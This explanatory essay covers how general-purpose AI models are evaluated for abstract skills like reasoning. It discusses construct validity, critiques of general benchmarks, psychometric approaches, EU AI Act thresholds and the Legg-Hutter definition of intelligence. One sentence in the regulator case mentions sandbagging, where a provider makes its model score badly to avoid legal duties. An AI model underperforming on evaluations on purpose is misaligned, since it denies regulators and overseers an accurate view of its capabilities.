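# Testing general-purpose AI models for abstract skills when no task is defined

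## Why models with no set task are tested on abstract skills

In an AI evaluation, evaluators give a model inputs and score its outputs to find out what it can do. For decades the inputs came from a single job, such as transcribing speech or translating French, and the score measured how well a system did that job. By contrast, developers train the general-purpose models of the 2020s on very broad data and offer them for almost any use, and much of the testing has moved to abstract skills such as reasoning or intelligence. Measurement specialists call such a property a construct. Testers cannot observe it directly, so they have to infer it from behaviour.

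### One system, one task

Testing rival systems on the same data goes back to early work on machine reading. Around 1960 each laboratory tried its own method on its own samples, so nobody could tell which method was best. Highleyman and Kamentsky at Bell Labs had 50 people write out letters and digits, put 1,800 of the characters on punch cards, and shared the cards with other laboratories. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) reports that one method with a reported accuracy of 78.4% got only 19.6% of these characters right. Bledsoe, one of its inventors, later trained it on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on characters from the other ten, which was probably the first documented use of a held-out test set. Holding data back matters because a program can memorize its training examples without learning anything that works on new ones.

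DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, built a programme on this idea in 1986. Speech recognition had a poor reputation at the time. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had written in 1969 that the field relied on glamour and deceit. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of a pioneer of statistical speech recognition, describes how Charles Wayne, who ran the new programme, responded. Every site worked on the same task, with the same training and test material and an automatic metric fixed in advance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a neutral body, prepared the test data and acted as referee. DARPA later used this method, which became known as the Common Task Framework, for machine translation, text retrieval and summarisation. The framework consists of public training data, a group of competitors, and a referee who runs each entry on data the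 competitors have not seen.

Some researchers complained that working on common tasks felt like being back in first grade. But the method let newcomers join cheaply, gave funders proof of gradual progress, and kept claims narrow. One common task, from 1988, was to build a system that could handle spoken questions about flights between ten American cities. A score on that test supports a claim about spoken questions on flights, and nobody had much reason to infer more from it. Narrow claims can still be important. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the example of CASP, a contest in predicting the structure of proteins, where John Jumper and Demis Hassabis's models outperformed earlier methods by so much that the two shared in a Nobel Prize in 2024.

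Even when a task is defined, a high score does not guarantee a useful program. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a program that would predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. A team won in 2009 by combining 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used the combination. The gain did not justify the engineering work, and by then the company streamed films and could record what people watched, so predicted ratings mattered less. Still, because the task was defined, anyone could state exactly what the winners had achieved.

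### What a foundation model changes

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term "foundation model" for any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it hides the fact that the model is unfinished. Their main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of a text. Given a plain-language description of a task, it did a passable job on many tasks it had not been explicitly trained for. Schneider (2022) notes in *Foundation models in brief* that GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers, though its accuracy fell below 80% at three digits. An evaluator listing the model's tasks in advance would have had little reason to include addition.

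A foundation model has no set task, so the Common Task Framework lacks its first ingredient. Bommasani and colleagues call the model an intermediary asset, something like a part-finished product. They distinguish extrinsic evaluation, which scores a finished system on a specific task, from intrinsic evaluation, which assesses the foundation model itself. They discuss three ways to do intrinsic evaluation.

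The simplest is to score the model on its own training objective. For a language model that means measuring how well it predicts held-out text, usually as perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(word i | all earlier words) )

Here N is the number of words and p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Models with different objectives have no common scale, so perplexity can't be used to compare a next-word predictor with a model that matches images to captions. Few people care about next-word prediction for its own sake. Perplexity is useful only while it tracks something they do care about, such as the quality of the text, and Bommasani and colleagues expected it to stop doing so as uses became more varied.

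Another way to test such a model is to adapt it to many tasks, score each adapted version, and treat the total as a reflection of what the versions share. Large collections of tests, or meta-benchmarks, work this way. But a high total may come from a strong foundation model or from clever adaptation, and the total alone does not separate the two. Bommasani and colleagues also thought a score on SuperGLUE, a suite of language tests, might give a policymaker too little information, or mislead one. They doubted that such totals were a good basis for predicting behaviour on new tasks.

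The adaptation problem remains, though the methods have changed since 2021. Evaluators now mostly adapt a model with prompts and a harness, the surrounding software that supplies tools, memory and retries. OpenAI reports in a footnote to its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that it ran one of the main tests in its own harness, with two settings changed to match real use more closely. This may well be a fairer test of what a customer will get, but it also means the score measures the model and the harness together.

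Evaluators can test abstract skills by measuring a model's properties directly, "divorced from specific tasks", as Bommasani and colleagues wanted. They might check whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, or how persuasively it writes. A finding about persuasiveness is useful to someone worried about disinformation in a way that a total score across dozens of datasets is not. Researchers also discovered through direct exploration that GPT-3 could pick up a task from its prompt. Its developers had neither trained for nor anticipated this ability, and ordinary task scores would probably not have revealed it.

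They called how to carry out such measurement "a significant open question". They suggested borrowing from tests of people and letting people probe the models interactively, but warned that trust in the validity of direct measures would be hard to build. They also acknowledged in a footnote that direct evaluation may still require the tester to set the model a task. This means that the items in a test of "reasoning" can look exactly like those in a test of some narrow job, and the difference between the tests is the conclusion the tester wants to draw.

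### Why testers and developers prefer skills

Most benchmarks now test general abilities. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, classified 321 as "general capability" and 118 as "specific application". One reason is that nobody knows at release how people will use a model, and developers cannot test uses that do not exist yet.

Another reason is that narrow tests stop being useful over time. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reports 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The company then built a new version from flaws of the previous three months, partly because it feared the models had already encountered the older ones, and GPT-6 Astra scored 39%. The name of a skill stays in use longer than any such test. For example, the same page lists three successive versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles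 under the heading "Abstract reasoning", with scores of 98.5%, 95.0% and 99.9%.

Buyers and regulators want to compare models. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, a talk on the quality of benchmarks, Reuel points out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators of whether a model poses systemic risk. A finding that it does brings extra legal duties. Buyers also use benchmark scores to decide which model to try.

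Developers also have a commercial reason to report abstract skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes progress in "problem-solving" and in mathematical and scientific reasoning. Grill's *Constructing Capabilities* (2024) gives an older and starker example. When Google introduced its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023, it reported a capability called "general", with a score of 90% against 86.4% for OpenAI's model. The score came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Grill argues that such tests help to construct the capabilities they are used to report. A company chooses the questions, the metric and the label, then presents the result with the authority of science, which shapes what the public and investors believe the model can do. The same companies control much of the testing and profit from good results.

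This account explains the incentives convincingly, but it does not show that the capabilities are invented. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) accepts that capabilities are constructs that somebody has to create, but adds that creating one is not a fallacy and that a construct "simply" needs validation. On that view, Google's mistake, if it was one, was to offer no evidence that 57 exam subjects amount to generality. A critic who dismissed the model's general ability because the label came from a marketing team would have no better evidence.

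### Tasks and skills in a launch table

The benchmark table on the OpenAI page has forty rows. The selection below groups some of them by what each is meant to represent. Unlike a skill, a task has a specified input and a specified correct or useful output.

| Row | OpenAI's heading | GPT-6 Astra | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Database Migration Tasks | Coding | 63.9% | Task |
| SRE-Bench (working out a program's logic without its source code) | Cybersecurity | 88.0% | Task |
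| OpenScore String Quartets (reading printed music) | Professional | 0.84 | Task |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | Computer use | 72.6% | Family of tasks |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Academic | 97.6% | Family of tasks, often read as a skill |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Academic | 96.0% | Skill |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Abstract reasoning | 99.9% | Skill |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Professional | 61.2 | Skill |

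Most of the forty rows are tasks or families of tasks, yet the page opens by calling GPT-6 Astra the world's most intelligent model. Three Claude models score higher than it (65.7, 63.1 and 62.1) on the one row with "intelligence" in its name, while GPT-6 Astra is well ahead on the newest ARC-AGI puzzles. Both rows could be sound measurements, but "most intelligent" has no agreed meaning, so a reader can't tell which row to go by.

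GPQA is a borderline case, and companies label it differently. OpenAI files it under "Academic", while Anthropic's launch table for Claude Opus 4.5, as Reuel recounts, listed it as "graduate level reasoning", with a score of 87%. The benchmark consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Reuel doubts that it is good evidence of graduate-level reasoning, because it covers only those subjects and a model can pick an option without reasoning. That seems right about the label, but it doesn't follow that models answer the questions without reasoning, since a count of correct options can't show whether they reasoned.

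### From construct to claim

Every score of this kind involves four linked parts: a construct, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the result. GSM8K, an arithmetic benchmark that OpenAI released in 2021, is simple enough to illustrate all four. It has about 8,500 school-level word problems, including 1,319 in the test set. A problem of this type might read, "A shop sells 12 lamps on Monday and half as many on Tuesday, at $30 each. How much money does it take?"

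The construct is mathematical reasoning, and the task is to read a short problem in English and produce a number. Turning the construct into concrete items and a scoring rule is called operationalization, and here it already leaves out proof, geometry and deciding which problem is worth solving. The metric is usually the share of items where the model's final number matches the stored answer. A lucky guess therefore earns full marks even if the working is bad, while a perfectly worked answer earns nothing if the scoring program fails to recognise its format.

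Suppose a model scores 95%. Several claims might follow:

- It answered 95% of these items correctly.
- It can solve school word problems in English.
- It can reason mathematically.
- It can reason.

Arithmetic can partly support the step from the first claim to the second. If the 1,319 items were a random sample of such problems, the standard error would be √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,319), about 0.6 percentage points, so the true rate would probably lie within 1.2 points of 95%. No similar formula covers the later steps. The decimal places in a launch table show the precision of the metric, but the uncertainty about whether the test measures the intended skill can be far larger. This uncertainty affects both low and high scores. Taking a low score as proof that a model cannot reason, when the scoring program was rejecting its answer format, is as serious an error as taking 95% as proof of general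 reasoning.

### Kinds of validity

Whether the chain holds is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct. Cronbach and Meehl set out the idea in psychology in 1955. Validity depends on the claim being made and how the score is used, so a score that is valid for one purpose can be worthless for another. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a medical system tested on photographs of the retina. Good results support using the system to detect one eye disease, diabetic retinopathy, but reliance on it should stay within that scope, since competence at a defined task is different from fitness for a whole job.

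Evidence for construct validity comes in several kinds, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists for AI evaluation.

Content validity is the degree to which a test's items cover all the important parts of the construct. GSM8K has fair content validity as a test of school word problems but little as a test of mathematical reasoning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls this lack of coverage construct underrepresentation. It also describes construct-irrelevant variance, where something other than the construct affects the score, and gives the example of fluent, wordy answers that impress a grader.

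Convergent validity is agreement with other tests of the same construct. Discriminant validity is a lack of agreement with tests of different constructs. If GSM8K scores rose and fell exactly with reading comprehension scores, one would suspect that both tests measured reading. Agreement is easy to overrate because tests can share a bias. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) expresses the hope that, by the law of large numbers, many flawed benchmarks of mathematical reasoning will together give a good estimate. Averaging over many tests reduces errors that are independent of one another, but it doesn't reduce a bias that all the tests share. If every mathematics benchmark draws on problems already published online, scores on a hundred of them will agree and may all be too high.

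Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts performance outside the test. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* treats prediction as a core purpose of evaluation, since people test a system to learn how it will behave in use. Bommasani and colleagues likewise expected predictive validity to become a central criterion for direct measures of a model's properties. To check the predictive validity of GSM8K, researchers would have to collect, for example, a set of invoices and test whether models with higher GSM8K scores also make fewer mistakes in checking them.

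## Choosing between a named task and a general skill

A firm that wants a model to check invoices can test it on invoices without separately testing mathematical reasoning. Testing the general skill is worthwhile only if the invoice test would miss something the firm needs to know. Researchers disagree about whether testing a general skill is ever worthwhile. Some argue that no dataset can measure a general ability, so evaluators should stick to tasks they can name. Others reply that task scores provide little information about a model whose future tasks nobody can list.

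### The case against testing general skills

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that every dataset is finite, specific and tied to the context in which it was made. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book about a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the world, but whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outdoors. They think adding more images or questions would not fix a general benchmark, just as adding rooms would not fix the museum. They do not object to benchmarks as such. The Common Task Framework worked because the task was narrow, and they think researchers misused it by replacing the task with "vision" or "language understanding".

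One of the paper's two cases is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. It had 20 times as many categories and 100 times as many images as the popular datasets before it, and its creators presented it as covering "the image world". The categories came from 12 branches of WordNet, a database of English words built for another purpose, and ranged from particular dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India. Other researchers found that image searches in Hindi would have produced very different pictures of a "wedding" or a "spice". Objects in ImageNet also tend to be in the centre of the picture. A high ImageNet score is good evidence that a system can recognize those categories in that sort of photograph.

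The other case is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a suite of English tests. Its creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and cut the list mainly on practical grounds such as licences, awkward formats and whether models still had room to improve. Nine tasks remained: two on single sentences, three on similarity and paraphrase, and four on inference. The suite neglects negation and pragmatics (how people convey more than their words literally mean). It also mixes knowledge of English with knowledge of the world, which has no natural limit. Even so, when a Microsoft model passed the human score on the successor suite, SuperGLUE, in January 2021, the company called it "an important milestone toward general AI".

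Evaluators can address the complaint that tasks are chosen carelessly, but not the complaint that any set of tasks is finite. Raji and colleagues themselves expect a genuine test of an ability to use tasks chosen systematically or from a theory.

For broad questions Raji and colleagues would replace the benchmark with methods that look for weaknesses:

- test suites that deliberately cover each kind of input, and pairs of nearly identical items where a system gets one right and the other wrong
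- error analysis, and separate results for each group of people (an audit of face-analysis systems found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women, which the overall figures had hidden)
- ablation, which means removing parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes
- records of energy use, memory use and stability when the training data change.

These methods also use finite sets of items, but that matters less because a few failures are enough to establish a weakness, even though no number of successes can rule one out. However, a buyer can't tell from a list of weaknesses how often a model will succeed at something new.

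Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, make a different objection. They want to drop "intelligence" from evaluation and keep generality, by which they mean broad and reliable performance. They find three assumptions behind intelligence tests. Generality is the assumption that a system should do well across many tasks. Stability is the assumption that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability over time. Realism is the assumption that intelligence is a real property of the system and explains its scores. They accept generality and reject the other two. They define the generality of a model M as

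E(M) = average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q

where f is the model's score on a task, from 0 to 1, and Q is a probability distribution over tasks, roughly how often each kind of task comes up. The definition involves no fixed benchmark and no inner trait. An engineer can build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo without supposing that it has "athletic intelligence", and one who tunes it only for handball and badminton may find that it can't play polo.

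Dhar and colleagues point out that one model may fail on trivial tasks while another with the same average fails only on the hardest. They therefore add a second measure, the reciprocal of how widely a model's successes spread over levels of difficulty. On its own, this measure can give a weaker model a higher score. By their formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder gets about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 2 gets about 1.2. Anyone who uses the measure therefore has to report the model's level of ability beside it.

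The paper's evidence against intelligence tests is thin. It compares scores on two versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles with LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, and with three task tests covering question answering, entity extraction and coding. It reports limited correlation but shows the results only in charts, and the text gives neither a correlation coefficient nor the number of models. If there were only a few models, a weak correlation could easily be due to chance. There is also little reason to expect scores on abstract puzzles to agree closely with people's votes. At most, the comparison suggests that ARC-AGI scores are a poor guide to results on the other four measures.

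A harder problem for their proposal is that somebody has to supply Q. A company with a year of usage logs can sample from them, but for a newly released model Q is a guess. The sample also needs many tasks, and adding more items to each task doesn't make up for having too few tasks. Suppose a model's accuracy varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. An average over 20 randomly chosen tasks then has a standard error of at least 20/√20, about 4.5 points, even if each task has a million items. Dhar and colleagues include this source of error in one step of their proof, but their final bound omits it and so makes broad testing look more precise than it is.

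### The case for testing abilities

José Hernández-Orallo distinguishes task-oriented from ability-oriented evaluation in *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2017). Task-oriented evaluation scores a system on the job it was built for, by having people judge it, giving it a set of problems, or matching it against other systems. Ability-oriented evaluation tries to describe what the system can do in general. Doing well on a task doesn't establish general ability, because a machine can do the task "without featuring intelligence", as Hernández-Orallo put it in a 2014 lecture, *Artificial Intelligence Evaluation*. For example, a chess program's rating predicts how it will do at chess but not at draughts.

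He also co-wrote the fullest version of the argument, *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). The paper starts from the fact that people give general-purpose models tasks that no evaluator foresaw, such as writing a mathematical proof in the style of a Shakespeare play. Even BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, could not cover everything a general medical assistant might meet. If a smaller number of constructs underlies performance on many tasks, evaluators can measure those constructs and use them to predict performance on tasks they haven't tested. Wang and colleagues propose identifying the constructs, writing test items that measure them, and then checking that the results are reliable and valid.

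Proponents of testing abstract skills would still use task tests. If the goal is a program that drives safely, they would test its driving. If the goal is to predict how well a model will find its way in a new place, recognize a rotated shape and draw up plans for an engine, they would test its spatial reasoning.

In people, measures of cognitive ability predict school grades, among other things. For AI models, Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of 29 language models on 27 tasks, in which three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) accounted for much of the variation in scores. The analysis summarised existing scores, which is easier than predicting scores on a new task. Wang and colleagues also write that, if a system is good at communication, clinical reasoning and problem-solving, one could "confidently predict" its performance as a medical assistant without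 testing it on specific tasks, even in kinds of medicine that do not exist yet. This claim goes well beyond the evidence, and they offer no experiment with an AI system to support it.

### Generality in EU law

Some evaluators have to deal with generality because the law refers to it. Article 3(63) of the EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This definition is closer to the breadth Dhar and colleagues want to measure than to any hidden trait, so a regulator can apply it without deciding whether models have intelligence.

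In practice the first check is on computing power. Under the indicative test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which its *General FAQ* summarizes, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The threshold rose tenfold although no model had become less general, so it is best read as a convenient cut-off.

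The test allows exceptions in both directions. A model that passes the threshold and generates text but can only transcribe speech competently does not count as general-purpose, according to a Commission example quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A model below the threshold can count if it is general enough, but the guidelines do not define "significant generality", as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

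Extra duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider can argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

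### How well the arguments hold up

Ability tests for people are also finite. A typical one has a few dozen items in one language, written by people from one culture. If being finite were enough to rule out general claims from GLUE, it would also rule them out from these tests and from opinion polls. Yet a pollster can learn about millions of voters from a thousand because she can draw them at random from a known population. Nobody can draw at random from all possible reasoning problems, so the designers of human tests rely on other evidence, chiefly that people who do well on one set of items do well on others, and that scores predict things like grades. Raji and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest as a demand for such evidence. ImageNet and GLUE did not provide it, but that doesn't show that no test could.

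The evidence supporting human tests does not apply to models. Wang and colleagues give the example of processing speed, which psychologists treat as a sign of intelligence in people. Small language models usually answer faster than large ones, but nobody considers them more intelligent for that reason. Dhar and colleagues cite decades of argument over whether IQ tests measure intelligence even in people.

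The argument for ability testing also has a gap, since it assumes that models have abilities stable enough to measure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they take this assumption from behavioural science. Rust (2026), in *When Intelligence Left the Test*, questions it for AI. He writes that classical tests assume an ability exists before the test samples it, which is doubtful for a system that adapts during a conversation. Wang and colleagues raise similar concerns, noting that reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire can substantially change a language model's answers. They also ask whether a model told to play a different character is still the same test-taker.

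They suggest comparing how much one model's scores vary with how much scores differ between models. If a model scores 70, 71 and 72 under three wordings of the instructions, and two other models score 55 and 85, it makes sense to speak of the first model's score. If the three wordings give 50, 71 and 90, the model has no single score to report, and publishing only the 50 misleads readers as much as publishing only the 90.

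Dhar and colleagues argue that scores on different tasks can rise and fall together merely because the tasks make overlapping demands, with no general intelligence behind them. They may be right, but a forecaster can use the pattern either way, as long as it holds on new tasks and under new prompts. Their own method has the same condition, because an average over sampled tasks predicts future performance only if future tasks come from a similar mix. Both sides can check whether their predictions hold by leaving whole tasks out of the analysis and predicting the scores on them.

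### A decision rule and three cases

What to test depends on the decision that the score will inform:

1. If the evaluators can describe the inputs and a good output, and can collect typical cases, they should test that task.
2. If the decision covers many tasks but they can list them, they should sample from the list and report how performance varies across it.
3. If they cannot list the tasks, they should test a skill, and check that its scores predict results on tasks they held back.

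A hospital choosing a model to summarize patient notes has a named task, and its doctors know what a summary must not leave out. It should draw a random sample of notes from its own wards, have clinicians mark serious errors in the summaries, and break the results down by department and type of patient. It can also test paired items, for example by changing "no known allergies" to "known allergies" and checking whether the summary changes. If clinicians find no serious errors in the summaries of 300 notes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. A score for "clinical reasoning" adds little here, and a model with a mediocre score may still be the best summarizer. Such a score would be more useful if the hospital wanted an assistant for whatever its staff might ask. *Beyond Benchmarks*, by Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, applies the psychometric approach to generalist medical AI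 of that kind.

A regulator has less freedom because the Act sets the question it must answer. It can settle easy cases by computing power, but for a disputed one, such as the transcription model, it needs to know how many distinct kinds of work the model does competently. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the Commission's research service, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose testing four domains: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. This is the second rule with domains in place of a list of tasks. They chose the four from a list of 14 and concede that another selection might be defensible. They set no pass mark, so officials would still have to decide how competent and how broad a model must be.

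Identifying high-impact capabilities requires comparing a model with the best models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another study for the same service, combines several benchmarks into one weighted score and compares it with a reference model's score. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. The worked example uses four benchmarks, more than 30 models, and GPT-4o as the reference. GPT-4o is now far from the most advanced model, and the best models have nearly exhausted GPQA Diamond, one of the four benchmarks, so the regulator would need to update the method every six months, as the study recommends. A provider that wants to avoid extra duties also has a reason to make its model score badly, which is rarely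 a problem for buyers. The study proposes safeguards against this.

A developer comparing two training runs may not need to name a skill at all. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, relay a distinction between evaluation for development, for selecting a model, for deployment and for research. In development the immediate question is which run did better, and the developer can test both on the same items in the same harness and compare them item by item. Suppose that on 1,000 items run A gets 700 right and run B gets 730. If the results are treated as two separate samples, the 3-point gap has a standard error of about 2 points and could well be noise. But if the runs differ on only 150 items, with B alone right on 90 and A alone right on 60, comparing them item by item lowers the standard error to about 1.2 points, and the gap looks real. Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) likewise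 list item-level answers among the ways to tell how far an altered model differs from its original. The developer can also read the 150 items to see what changed. If most of B's gains are on questions about unit conversion, it would be wrong to say in the release notes that B reasons better.

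## Defining the skill

Evaluators have to define a general skill before they can write test items for it. Everyday usage is little help, because teachers, logicians and engineers mean different things by a term like "mathematical reasoning". Social scientists have long had the same problem with concepts such as democracy and ideology. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators of generative AI should borrow social scientists' methods, and they adapt a scheme that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001.

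### Four levels between a word and a score

The scheme separates four levels:

- The background concept is everything people mean by a term, including meanings that conflict.
- The systematized concept is an explicit definition. It picks some of those meanings and says what observable evidence would count.
- The measurement instrument is whatever puts the definition into practice, such as items, instructions for graders and scoring rules.
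- The measurements are the scores that the instrument gives for a particular system.

The background concept of mathematical reasoning, for example, covers solving a word problem, proving a theorem, finding the mistake in someone else's proof, estimating, and deciding which problem is worth working on. Researchers in mathematics education disagree about what belongs on this list, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about what "reasoning" means.

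A tester might systematize the concept as "the ability to get from the facts of an unfamiliar algebra or geometry problem to its answer, by steps that each follow from what came before". This definition excludes estimation, choosing which problem to solve, and problems the model has already seen. It also makes the steps count as well as the answer. The tester then picks indicators, the observable quantities that stand for the skill, and decides how to combine them. For this skill, a problem might count as solved only if the answer is right and every step is valid.

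The instrument could then be 200 newly written problems, a marking guide for two mathematicians, a rule for settling their disagreements, and an average. The measurement might be 74% for one model in one harness.

Most AI benchmarks move from the background concept to the instrument with little definition in between. Wallach and colleagues point out that MATH, a set of competition problems, starts from "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath starts from AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. People cite both as evidence of mathematical reasoning. Benchmarks also differ in whether they score answers, steps, or how many steps are redundant. Their documentation usually gives only a partial definition, so the choice of data determines the rest. A tester who downloads 500 competition problems because their short answers are easy to check has defined "mathematical reasoning"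 as solving competition problems with short answers, perhaps without noticing.

The definition of a skill can determine which model ranks higher. Suppose model P gets 90 of 100 answers right, but only 70 of them with valid steps throughout, while model Q gets 84 right and 80 with valid steps. P leads by six points on a dataset that stores only final answers, but Q leads by ten if graders also mark the steps. Someone who reads "mathematical reasoning: 90%" can't tell that the ranking came from a choice of definition.

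Graders can also end up supplying the missing definition. Wallach and colleagues describe two stereotype benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, whose crowdworkers had only a loose definition of a stereotype. The crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization counts as one, and they may have reached different answers from one another.

A written definition also lets more people object, because a mathematics teacher can criticize a paragraph about what counts as reasoning much more easily than a scoring script. A definition helps testers locate faults too. Other researchers have found that models' scores on mathematical tasks vary with how often particular numbers appear in the training data. The definition above doesn't mention how common a number is, so a tester using it would know to repair the test items rather than the definition.

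Some evaluators told Wallach and colleagues that they already think about their assumptions. Wallach and colleagues replied that writing them down should then take little work. The order isn't rigid. A tester who finds that marking every step costs too much can go back and change the definition, as long as she reports the change.

### A formal definition still involves choices

One might hope that mathematics could settle the definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made the most ambitious attempt. They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they turned this into a formula:

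Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses an action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the chance of each observation and reward. Guessing the number of heads in two coin tosses, for money, is an example.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
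- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights favour simple environments, in line with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, gets a very low score because chess is a fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue does poorly in other environments. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every input. Legg and Hutter therefore offer Υ as a definition that practical tests could approximate.

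The formula still involves choices, such as how many rounds to count. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 and the second 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid picking a time horizon, so they capped the total reward in each environment at 1. Each environment then determines how much early rewards count relative to later ones.

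The weights matter more. Suppose there are only three environments, consisting of school, competition and research problems.

| | School | Competition | Research | Equal weights | Weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

With equal weights, A is ahead. With half the weight on research, A gets 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50, and B gets 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. The change in weights alone puts B ahead. If the other two environments split the remaining weight equally, B leads once research has a little over 36%.

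In Legg and Hutter's formula, weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 would arise if the shortest programs for the three environments were 2, 2 and 1 bits long. But a program's length depends on its language, which is set by the choice of reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter call the shortest program's length, K, "nearly independent" of this choice. A translator program lets one machine run another's programs, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for reasonable machines. However, each weight is 2^(−K), so a shift of ten bits can change it by a factor of 1,024.

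Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when its own reference machine is also used for scoring. Whatever action AIXI chooses first, we can construct an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other action leads to the maximum reward. If we give this environment a weight of 0.999 and shrink all the other weights to a thousandth of their original values, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with any other action can score at least 0.999. Shrinking the weights this much adds only about ten bits to each program, so requiring a small translation constant between reference machines doesn't prevent the problem.

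They also proved that any policy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, gets nearly the top score under some reference machine, and concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". Hutter is an author of both papers.

Leike and Hutter accept the objection that such machines are contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule for telling them from natural ones. A rule could require that the machine be easy to translate into some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Ordinary machines are also biased. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex.

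Among other definitions, François Chollet's is based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and a recent definition of artificial general intelligence builds on a theory of human abilities. A formal definition is still useful because it makes the weights explicit, so people can debate them. In many benchmarks, the weight of algebra relative to geometry depends only on how many problems of each kind someone happened to find.

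### Whether reasoning is a process or a result

A definition of reasoning also has to specify whether the word refers to how a system reaches its answers or to which answers it gets right.

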